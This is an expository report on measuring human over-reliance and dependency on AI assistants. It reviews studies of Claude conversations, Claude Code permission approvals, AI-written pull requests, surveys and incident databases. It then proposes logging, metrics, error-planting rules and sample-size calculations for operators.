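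Other questionnaires adapt the criteria for addiction, such as needing to use AI more and more, feeling distressed without it, or having tried to cut down and failed. In *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux object that there is little evidence of an addiction to ChatGPT, and that scales built on these criteria can make ordinary use look like an illness. Yankouskaya and colleagues consider the addiction model too narrow and argue that dependency on an LLM need not be harmful.

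The objection is persuasive for work. An accountant may use AI more each month because it has improved, and be annoyed when it fails in the week her accounts are due, just as she would have been if her spreadsheet had failed. These answers suggest addiction only if she also can't control her use and it is doing her serious harm. Addiction criteria can identify such people, but someone like Beth could lose a skill without meeting any of the criteria.

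Emotional dependency is a different construct. Ibrahim and colleagues describe it as an inappropriate attachment to an LLM for support or companionship, which may displace relationships with people. A man who talks to a chatbot every night instead of seeing his friends may still do his job just as well. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may feel no attachment to her assistant. Adding the two *LLM-D12* scores could give both people the same total. A test of unaided work would not measure the man's attachment, so researchers would have to ask him about his relationships repeatedly over time.

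### Separating skill from willingness

Questionnaires can suggest that someone has become less willing to work without AI, but observing what she does is better evidence. For example, Carol left eight of ten urgent letters unanswered when her AI assistant was out of service, although she says she could manage without it and her test score suggests she could.

An office could also test for dependency without waiting for an outage, by making the assistant optional for simple letters that take about as long to write without it as to request and check. If Carol used to write such letters herself and now always asks for a draft, she has become less willing to write them. The letters have to be simple because using the assistant for a long one may just be a sensible way to save time.

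A low score on an unaided test can also come from lack of effort. The office could offer a randomly chosen half of the clerks an afternoon off for a good result. If their scores return to the old level while the others' stay low, the clerks still have the skill and had stopped trying. If the reward makes no difference, lost skill is the more likely explanation, although the reward may have been too small.

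Regular testing can affect the skill it measures, because every letter written without the assistant is also practice. Clerks tested weekly may keep a skill they would otherwise have lost, and the office would then underestimate the assistant's effect on clerks who aren't tested. Testing twice a year, with new letters each time, would interfere less.

To measure how much skill staff have lost, an employer needs their unaided scores from before they started using AI. Many employers can no longer collect these, but they can still ask a randomly chosen group to work without AI one day a week, then compare that group's unaided scores with those of other staff a year later. Higher scores in the group would show that regular practice preserves or rebuilds skill, but not how much skill staff had already lost when the comparison began.

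## What do usage logs, surveys and incident records show?

Most of the measurements so far required researchers to plant errors, watch people work or take away their AI assistant. Logs, workplace records, surveys and incident reports cover far more people, using AI for their own purposes. But they rarely include the correct answers, so they seldom show how many wrong answers people accepted.

### A week of conversations with Claude

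*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025, to find ones that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It treated "reliance and dependency" as one of four conditions that might make such distortion more likely.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest on a four-level scale. Anthropic's own summary of the research gives the approximate frequencies.

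| Reliance and dependency | What the rating means | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI is one resource among many, and the user functions normally without it | Nearly all conversations |
| Mild | The user turns to AI out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without AI and takes many problems to it | 1 in 450 to 500 |
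| Severe | The user can't function without AI | 1 in 2,500 |

About 600 conversations in the sample were severe cases. Some of the users in them asked for guidance before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 40,000 severe cases daily.

This scale detects only the dependency that people reveal in what they type. Beth, the clerk whose unaided letters got worse, and Carol, who left urgent letters unanswered during the outage, might never mention these problems to their assistants. The first step could easily exclude a programmer who can no longer write code alone, because her conversations are technical. The figure of 1 in 2,500 is therefore not an estimate of how many people have lost a skill.

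The share of conversations that show severe dependency can also differ from the share of people who are severely dependent. Suppose 1,000 people have 25 conversations each, and ten of the 25,000 conversations show severe dependency. If all ten came from one person, 0.1% of users are severely dependent. If they came from ten people, the figure is 1%. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't distinguish these cases or follow anyone over time.

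Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones and found that more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only when the human chose "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated 1 in 5,000 conversations as severe, about half of the reported severe cases would be false alarms. The screening step also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. The researchers caution against treating their rates as precise.

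Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models rated conversations from Anthropic's product. The researchers published their instructions to the models, so another company could repeat the analysis on its own data, but outsiders can't recheck these conversations.

The logs contain a few direct signs that people acted on what Claude told them. The model flagged 0.018% of conversations as containing evidence that users had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The true rate is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't return to say so.

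User ratings would be a poor warning sign of over-trust. People gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Ratings fell below the usual level only when there were signs that people had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't really their own. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably.

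### Doubts that people raise in the chat

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measures more directly whether people scrutinise outputs. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A model marked whether each conversation contained any of 11 behaviours, such as checking a fact or asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. In these conversations, people gave more instructions but questioned the result less.

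| Behaviour | Difference when Claude made an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |

People may trust work more when it looks finished. They may also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see checks made outside the chat. Accuracy may matter less for some artifacts, such as the layout of a web page. The comparison can't separate these explanations, because people who ask for an app differ from people who ask a question about law.

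The index also counts questions put to Claude itself, which aren't independent checks, and records nothing when a clerk opens the statute instead.

The sample also favours engaged users, because it includes only conversations with several exchanges. It leaves out people who ask one question, copy the answer and leave, and they may be the most likely to accept an answer unchecked. In 85.7% of the sampled conversations, people built on earlier replies to refine their work. Refinement includes requests that need no checking, such as asking for a shorter letter, so this figure doesn't show that most users scrutinize what they get. Conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely as others to include a question about Claude's reasoning, but they may also have been longer, giving people more chances to ask one.

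### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is an AI system that can edit files and run commands. It traditionally asked for permission before each action, so its logs record whether the user approved it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approve 97% of these requests.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve permission requests without reading them. That may well be true, but the approval rate can't prove it. If 97% of the commands are harmless, someone who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%. The rate also leaves out people who no longer see the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

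Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently exercise judgement about some of what the agent proposes. But a rejected plan doesn't necessarily contain a mistake, because the user may just prefer another approach.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. During a coding task, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

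The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial reason to stress how poorly people review the requests. The study still gives much stronger evidence of unchecked approval than the 97% figure does, because the researchers knew which command people should have refused.

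Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

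That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence of a check. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as happening because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The experienced users may also have supervised the agent differently from the start, since they were unusually heavy users. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 had averaged about five a day.

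People may still check work that an agent did under automatic approval. A developer can let the agent run for half an hour and then read every line it changed, and a colleague may review the code afterwards. Anthropic can't observe those later reviews, but an employer can see them in its own records.

### Twice as many code changes

Software teams usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

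At the company studied, the average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of all its pull requests as written by AI. Human review became less common during the study.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
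| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly.

These percentages don't show how much more work reviewers did. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If the earlier shares in the table applied in early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests then and 211 of every 310 later. The number they reviewed more than doubled, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to 99.

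Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the steady rate of reversals doesn't show that the lighter review did no harm. The invented figures below show two situations that would produce the same rate.

| | Before | Later, if review still works | Later, if people miss more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Changes with a serious error | 40 | 124 | 248 |
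| Errors noticed and reversed | 20 | 62 | 62 |
| Share of changes reversed | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Errors still in the product | 20 | 62 | 186 |

In the middle column, developers and automated reviewers keep the code as reliable as before. In the last column, the error rate has doubled and the share of errors people notice has halved. Someone who sees only the 2% can't tell which has happened.

He and colleagues also found that in the 7 and 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. This measure also depends on somebody finding the bug, and two weeks may be too short to reveal an error that appears only under heavy use. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

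The merge rate has the same weakness as any agreement rate, and an approval without comments doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. Authors may also have tested the AI's code before submitting it. The automated reviewers may share some errors with the model that wrote the code.

Studies of other software projects disagree about whether AI-written code gets less scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments than those from humans, but were merged faster. Comment counts may overstate human attention, since review bots wrote about half of the comments at He's company.

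*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that whether code gets reviewed may depend more on who contributes it than on whether they used AI. Across 224 organizations, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors could account for it. The most heavily automated contributors already had a review rate of only about 50% in early 2024, before they were using coding agents.

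### What people say about their own checking

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a log. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. According to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, the study found that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% are making mistakes in their work because of AI.

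The 66% figure for relying on AI without checking is probably a share of people who use AI at work, not of everyone surveyed. The study also found that 66% of all respondents use AI regularly, and it is unlikely that all of them rely on it unchecked. Either way, the figure is a share of people, not the share of AI answers that go unchecked.

The wording of such a question can change the result enormously. Suppose everyone in an office uses 200 AI answers a year and evaluates 99% of them, skipping the rest at random. If a survey asks whether they have ever used an answer without evaluating it, 87% should say yes:

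1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87

If it asks whether they usually do so, nobody should. Both results would be accurate descriptions of the same careful office.

People may also disagree about what counts as evaluating an answer. An expert who recognizes a right answer at once could reasonably say either that she evaluated it or that she didn't. Someone else might count a quick look for spelling mistakes as evaluation.

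People also misremember how often they skip checking. They are likely to forget most of the times they used an unchecked answer that turned out to be right, because nothing notable happened. They are more likely to remember one that embarrassed them. Some will also hesitate to admit carelessness, especially if they think their employer might see their survey responses.

The 56% reflects only mistakes that people know about. A worker who checks everything may find several errors in a month and remember making one or two of them herself, while one who checks nothing may be unaware of any. Comparing their answers could make the careful worker look worse.

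The survey is still good evidence that many workers in many countries have relied on AI without evaluating it. It can't give a rate for any particular service, and people answered it before most of today's systems existed.

### Incidents and court filings

Incident records cover cases where something went wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, to estimate how often over-reliance was involved. They had GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each classify 1,339 incidents by title and description. They defined over-reliance broadly, including accepting outputs without adequate verification and failing to supervise a system. They counted an incident only if all three models classified it as involving over-reliance, and 147 incidents (11%) met that standard.

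To test the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. Their agreement score, corrected for chance agreement, was 0.528, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this moderate.

The paper says the models had labelled half of the 100 incidents as over-reliance, but its results give the share as 37%. If 37% is right, the researcher agreed with 26 of the models' 37 positive labels and found over-reliance in 11 of the other 63 incidents. If the same proportions held throughout the database, this researcher would have counted about 310 cases instead of 147. A second person might have reached a different number. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore recommend using more human raters and a larger sample before making strong quantitative claims.

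It is also hard to judge from a short description written after the harm occurred whether someone over-relied on AI. A reporter who knows that a diagnosis was wrong may write that the doctor followed the AI blindly, even if the doctor spent an hour considering its output.

Court filings with invented citations are clearer evidence that nobody checked, but counting them doesn't show how common the problem is unless we also know how many filings lawyers used AI for. Suppose judges identify 200 such filings one year and 400 the next. If the total number of filings involving AI rose from 20,000 to 80,000, the rate fell from 1% to 0.5%. If the total stayed at 20,000, the rate doubled to 2%.

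The number of invented citations found in court filings also depends on how thoroughly courts check. A court that began checking every citation automatically could find more invented cases even if lawyers had become more careful. It would still miss lawyers who filed AI-written briefs without checking them but whose citations happened to be correct. Incident databases also miss unchecked acceptance unless it causes harm that someone discovers and reports.

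The 11% is a share of reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often people over-rely on AI either. It could rise because people became less careful or because fewer incidents of another kind, such as deepfake fraud, were reported.

### Why the figures range from 0.04% to 97%

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permission requests approved | All requests that users saw |
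| 66% | People who say they rely on AI output without evaluating it | Probably people who use AI at work |
| 32% | Pull requests with no human review | All pull requests at one company |
| 11% | Incidents that three models attributed to over-reliance | All incidents in a database |
| 0.04% | Conversations showing severe dependency | A week of consumer conversations with Claude |

These figures can't be averaged, but the largest differences between them aren't contradictions. Someone who uses one unchecked answer a month and reports it in a survey would be among the 66%. If he never says anything to Claude that suggests dependency, none of his conversations would be in the 0.04%.

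The clearest pattern across the sources is that people intervene less often when they have more to review. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many requests, and reviewers at He's company commented on a smaller share of pull requests as the number grew. People have limited time, so more output usually means less attention for each item. Some of this decline may be sensible, but neither the logs nor the company's records include the error rates and costs needed to judge how much.

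The evidence conflicts on whether people become more or less vigilant with experience. Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a session, but its long-time users interrupted the agent more often than new users did. Both findings could be true if people tire of approving small steps but learn over several months when to intervene. The difference could also come from comparing hired testers with enthusiasts who use the product five times a day.

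The sources also conflict on harm, since many workers say AI has led them to make mistakes, but the rate of reversals at He's company hardly changed. That company's tests and automated reviewers may have caught errors that an ordinary office would have missed, or perhaps nobody has found the errors yet. Of these sources, only the study of permission requests had both a known right answer and a count of everyone who faced the choice. Its testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, but they weren't working on their own projects.

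## How can these measures run alongside accuracy and latency?

Anthropic's test of permission requests had a known right answer and a record of each tester's choice. An operator who wants a similar figure for ordinary work has to collect both while the service is running.

Latency, the time a system takes to respond, is easy to log because it needs only two timestamps. Measuring accuracy takes questions with known answers but no users, so an operator can run the model on them every night. To measure over-reliance, the operator has to link three records for each answer: what the assistant wrote, what the person did with it, and whether it was right. Separate totals aren't enough because they don't show which answers people accepted.

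These records are usually stored in different places and arrive at different times. The assistant's text is on its server, and the letter the clerk sent is in the housing office's case system. The office may not learn whether the notice period was right until a lawyer reviews the letter or a tenant appeals, perhaps months later. A shared reference number lets the office link the text, the letter and the outcome. A minimal record might look like this:

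| Field | Example | When the office records it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 48213 | When the answer appears |
| Versions of the model and the screen | Model 7, layout B | When the answer appears |
| Task and stakes | Notice period, high | When the answer appears |
| Clerk's first answer | None, because the software didn't ask | Before the answer appears |
| Exact answer shown | "Two months" | When the answer appears |
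| What the clerk did | Sent it unchanged | When she sends the letter |
| Signs of a check | Opened the statute | When she sends the letter |
| Time from answer to letter | 89 seconds | When she sends the letter |
| Right answer | One month | 12 days later |
| Reason for the review | Random audit | 12 days later |

The office has to store the exact answer because the assistant may answer differently if someone asks again. It also has to record why each letter was reviewed. Letters that tenants complain about are wrong more often than letters in general, so mixing them with a random sample would make the assistant look worse than it is. If someone copies an answer out of a chat window and leaves, the operator should record the outcome as unknown, not as an acceptance.

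### Lee's four families of measures

*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) proposes four families of measures that an operator could calculate from records like these.

| Family | Question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happened? | Final accuracy, improvement over the person alone, avoidable errors |
| Reliance and interaction | How did people use the AI? | Accept-on-wrong, changed-to-wrong, reliance slope, time taken to accept or override |
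| Safety and harm | What went wrong? | Near misses, reversed decisions, cases where someone should have asked a supervisor and didn't |
| Learning and readiness | What changed over time? | Whether good habits last, and whether they carry over to a new model |

Three of the reliance measures matter most here:

accept-on-wrong = wrong AI answers that the person adopted ÷ all wrong AI answers

changed-to-wrong = right first answers that the person changed to wrong ones ÷ all cases

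reliance slope = share of right AI answers adopted − share of wrong AI answers adopted

Across the 200 notices to quit, the clerk accepted 28 of the AI's 40 wrong answers, so accept-on-wrong is 0.70. This is the same as the plain over-reliance rate. Changed-to-wrong is 18 ÷ 200, or 0.09. She accepted 139 of the 160 right answers, or 0.87, so her reliance slope is 0.87 − 0.70, or 0.17.

Changed-to-wrong measures how much damage occurs, not how easily the AI misleads someone. If the AI's error rate fell from 20% to 2% and the clerk remained just as easy to mislead, her score would fall from 0.09 to 0.009. The measure also requires a first answer, which most services don't have. Lee lists "AI-harm" separately, under safety, but its formula always gives the same number as changed-to-wrong. Neither formula accounts for whether the AI was wrong, so if the clerk abandons a right answer because she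 misread the statute, both attribute her error to the AI.

The reliance slope needs no first answer, which makes it more practical. Lee treats a higher slope as a sign of better calibration, but the slope can also rise when people ignore the AI. If the clerk had kept all her first answers, they would have matched 90 of the AI's 160 right answers and 10 of its 40 wrong ones. Her slope would have been 0.56 − 0.25, or 0.31, almost twice her actual slope, while her accuracy would have fallen from 75.5% to 60%. An operator should therefore show the two shares separately instead of subtracting one from the other.

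One of the learning measures, the "calibration gap", has a more serious flaw because it rewards overconfidence. It is the average distance between a person's stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and a smaller gap is supposed to be better. The clerk is right 75.5% of the time. If she honestly reports 75.5% confidence every time, her gap is 0.37, but if she claims 100% confidence every time, it falls to 0.245.

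Lee presents the scheme as a starting point and reports no data from a service that uses it. The scheme is useful mainly as a list of what to record. Lee also suggests sampling cases when right answers are slow or expensive to obtain, and anonymizing the records. Anonymizing them matters because a log like the clerk's also records in detail how she works.

### Tests before release

An operator can look for some problems before anyone uses a new model, such as wording that makes people rely on an answer whether or not it is right. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rel-A.I.* with a trivia game. Participants saw a question and the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later and score nothing. Each of the three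 experiments had 50 participants.

People relied on confident openings 95.2% of the time and on doubtful ones 9.6% of the time. Reliance also depended on the rest of the conversation. People relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", 52.4% of the time when the AI usually sounded certain and 57.4% when it usually sounded doubtful. (The paper's text gives 49% and 54%, but the gap is the same.) A greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of only 1.68%. The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on models they see as more competent, but that figure is a correlation with participants' opinions of the AI.

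To apply the method to a new model, an operator would collect the phrases the model uses most often and show them to people alongside the old model's phrases. This would show whether the new wording leads people to rely on the model more, but not whether they accept more wrong answers, because participants never see an answer they could judge. The points also didn't affect participants' pay.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests models without human participants. A language model writes 500 user queries for each of six behaviours, and another model scores the replies by deducting points from ten. Several of the behaviours bear on over-reliance and dependency, including correcting a user's false belief, helping a student learn without giving away the answer, and leaving important life decisions to the user. In the test of that last behaviour, the simulated user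 asks the assistant to decide and promises to act on its reply. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. The models typically hesitated and then recommended a course of action anyway.

Such a test is useful for comparing versions of a model, because behaviour can change sharply between them. On a test of whether the assistant declines to act as a user's partner or financial adviser, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. But a low score isn't always a fault. For example, an experienced user may prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. The scoring is also uncertain. Agreement between the judge, o3, and the average crowdworker rating was 0.583, where 1 is perfect, although individual crowdworkers agreed even less with the average of the others (0.320).

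These tests measure the model's replies, not how people use them. A developer could also have a language model play the user for a whole conversation and count how often it accepts a wrong answer, but that count would be a poor estimate of human behaviour. A simulated clerk has no letters due by noon and no printed statute on the desk. Leading models also often make the same mistakes, so the simulated clerk may accept a false figure that a real clerk would recognize at once. Simulated users are better for finding replies worth testing on people.

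A small panel can provide that test. Suppose the office recruits 80 clerks and gives each one 20 answers, four of them wrong, about fictional tenants. Half the clerks use the current version of the assistant and half use the new one. This gives 160 responses to wrong answers for each version, about enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45% in the share that clerks accept. The wrong answers should be mistakes the model made during accuracy testing, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The panel should also record how often clerks accept right answers, since a version that made them reject everything would otherwise look like a success.

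Before running a panel, the operator has to decide which mistakes to worry about. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, which Passi, Vorvoreanu and Kikin-Gil (2025) also published as a technical report, gives product teams a list of questions for this. The questions cover what mistakes the AI can make, how often it makes them, how hard they are to notice, what happens if people accept them, and which users are most at risk. Teams write down the result and imagine the news headline if things go wrong. They then test whether the design helps users understand the system's limits, signals when to verify, and makes verification easier.

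Vorvoreanu and colleagues say their team used this process on various Microsoft products. The process includes measuring task accuracy and time on task, but it doesn't specify what level of over-reliance should stop a release. The operator has to choose that level, preferably before seeing the panel's results.

### Finding wrong answers in a live service

After release, the operator needs to know which answers were wrong, and has four main ways to find out or to work around not knowing.

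| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for outcomes, such as appeals | Real errors with real consequences | Slow, and misses errors that nobody notices |
| Have experts audit a random sample | Representative of ordinary work | Expensive when errors are rare |
| Change the interface for a random group | Shows what caused a difference | Still needs right answers from somewhere |
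| Plant errors | Supplies known errors on demand | Can do harm, look artificial or change how people behave |

Appeals also miss the wrong answers that clerks caught, because tenants can appeal only against letters the office sent. If 30 appeals succeed, the assistant may have given 40 wrong answers or 400. To calculate accept-on-wrong, auditors have to sample from all the assistant's answers, including those clerks discarded.

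The best way to learn whether an interface feature works is to assign people at random to versions with and without it. The office could show half its clerks the relevant passage of the statute beside each answer, and the other half only a link. If auditors then find fewer wrong letters from the first group, the passage probably helped. Each clerk should keep the same version for every letter, because a clerk who learns from the passage while writing one letter may write the next one better even without it.

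The methods can also be used to check each other. If clerks accept 30% of planted errors but 60% of the natural errors found in an audit, the planted ones are probably too easy to spot. Airports have found a similar difference.

### What airports do

Airport security screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons they almost never see. To test them during real work, many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the false image. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that also appears if she misses a planted threat.

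In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Overall, screeners found 79% of the items in the 1,184 covert tests the researchers used. According to the model, if a screener has a 79% chance of finding a real item, someone one standard deviation better on planted images would have a chance of about 85%.

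But planted threats were easier to find than real ones, so an airport can use the scores to rank screeners but not to tell how many real weapons they would miss. One reason may be that some of the images look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search 600 images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the threat was at an odd angle to the other items in the bag, and screeners found these threats more easily. The researchers estimate that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. The effect is small, but an AI operator could easily introduce a larger one, for example by writing planted errors in a different style from the assistant's.

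Planting threats may make people better at finding real ones, but this is less certain. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so extra threats with immediate feedback should help. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite earlier research to support this, but didn't test it themselves. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found a growing share of planted threats over the four years. They may have improved, or they may have come to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year.

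The airport's data recorded hits and misses but not how often each screener flagged a harmless bag, so someone who reported every bag would get a perfect score. An operator measuring over-trust in AI therefore has to count the right answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. The researchers also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted threat. A clerk who questions an AI's answer could make the same mistake, so the software should make clear that an answer can be wrong even if it wasn't planted as a test.

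### Catching planted errors before they do harm

A false bomb exists only on the screener's screen. A false notice period can end up in a letter and cost a tenant her home, so the office should plant errors only if it can reliably intercept them. That requires some strict rules:

- The software must control the last step. It can plant an error in a draft letter, for example, if no letter can leave the office until the clerk presses "send" and the software has removed the error.
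- Whether or not the clerk notices, the software must show her the mistake and the right answer before she moves on. Otherwise she may remember the false figure and use it later.
- If she leaves the draft unfinished or the interception system fails, the software must correct the draft automatically and stop planting errors.
- The office must exclude emergencies, and any work where a person could act on the answer before the last step. A clerk on the telephone might read the false notice period to a tenant without ever pressing "send".
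- Staff should agree to the tests in advance and know that planted errors occur, though not where.

An ordinary chat assistant doesn't meet the first of these rules, because the operator has no way to intervene before a user acts on an answer. For example, someone who asks about a dose of medicine can read the answer and take the tablets. For questions like this, planted errors should be tested on a panel, using fictional cases.

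Coding agents are more suitable because the software can refuse to run a planted command even if the user approves it. Anthropic's study included a request to approve such a command, but only with hired testers.

Planting errors, even safely, increases the number of errors clerks see. If the assistant is wrong in 2% of its answers and the office plants an error in another 1%, clerks see 50% more errors than before. They may become more careful, or stop trusting good answers. The office should therefore plant few errors, show none to a randomly chosen group of clerks, and compare how the two groups treat the assistant's own errors. It must also leave planted errors out of the assistant's accuracy score.

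### How many errors are enough?

Finding natural errors takes many hours of labeling. If 2% of answers are wrong, auditors have to label about 5,000 outputs to find 100 errors, which takes more than 800 hours at ten minutes per output. If a better model lowers the error rate to 0.5%, they have to label about 20,000 to find the same number.

Auditors can save time by concentrating on suspicious outputs. Suppose 2% of all outputs are wrong, and a second model flags 10% of outputs, which contain 60% of the errors. The error rate among flagged outputs is 12%, so auditors can find 100 errors by labelling about 830. But the flagged errors may be the ones people find easiest to spot, so auditors still need a random sample of unflagged outputs. They then have to weight the results from each group by its share of all outputs.

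100 errors give only a rough estimate. If clerks accept 30 of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin is about 9 percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) = 0.09

The true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%. This calculation treats the 100 responses as independent. If they come from ten clerks who saw ten errors each, and some clerks are consistently more careful than others, the margin of error is wider. With a correlation of 0.2 between responses from the same clerk, it grows from 9 to about 15 points.

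Detecting a change takes many more errors, because the estimates for both periods are uncertain. The next table gives the number needed in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a real increase at the usual 5% significance level, assuming independent responses.

| Increase in wrong answers accepted | Planted errors per period | Outputs to label per period if 2% are naturally wrong |
|---|---|---|
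| 30% to 45% | 160 | 8,000 |
| 30% to 40% | 355 | 17,750 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,370 | 68,500 |

If an operator plants one error in every 100 outputs, collecting 1,370 planted errors takes 137,000 outputs. A service with a million suitable outputs a day could collect them in a few hours. A housing service that produces 10,000 answers about notice periods each quarter would need more than three years, and would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Small organizations can therefore detect only large changes in how their staff use the assistant.

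They can learn even less about individual clerks. Buser and colleagues found that when screeners caught less than 90% of planted threats, about 100 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, where 0 means the differences between scores are pure chance and 1 means the scores contain no error. As scores approached the maximum and became harder to tell apart, the number rose to 189. The researchers call 0.7 adequate for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job.

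The average screener saw 345 planted threats in half a year, but a clerk who handles 200 answers about notice periods in a quarter would see two planted errors, and would need more than 12 years to see 100. An employer who disciplined her for accepting both errors in a quarter would have almost no evidence.

### A dashboard

The next table shows how these figures might appear together for a housing service with 50 clerks. All the numbers are invented and cover one quarter, with 95% ranges in brackets.

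| Measure | Opening hours (low stakes) | Notice periods (high stakes) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 30,000 | 10,000 | Server log |
| Typical response time | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Server log |
| Accuracy | 99% (97–100%) | 95% (92–97%) | Audit of 400 random answers for each task |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80% (58–92%) | 30% (21–39%) | 20 and 100 planted errors |
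| Right answers rejected | 1% (0–3%) | 5% (3–8%) | The right answers in the audit |
| Checking rate | 5% (2–11%) | 46% (37–56%) | Brief questions after 100 random answers for each task |

The 80% for opening hours is not a concern, since those answers are rarely worth checking. The service should not combine the two columns, because an overall acceptance rate would change whenever tenants asked more questions of one kind, even if no clerk behaved differently.

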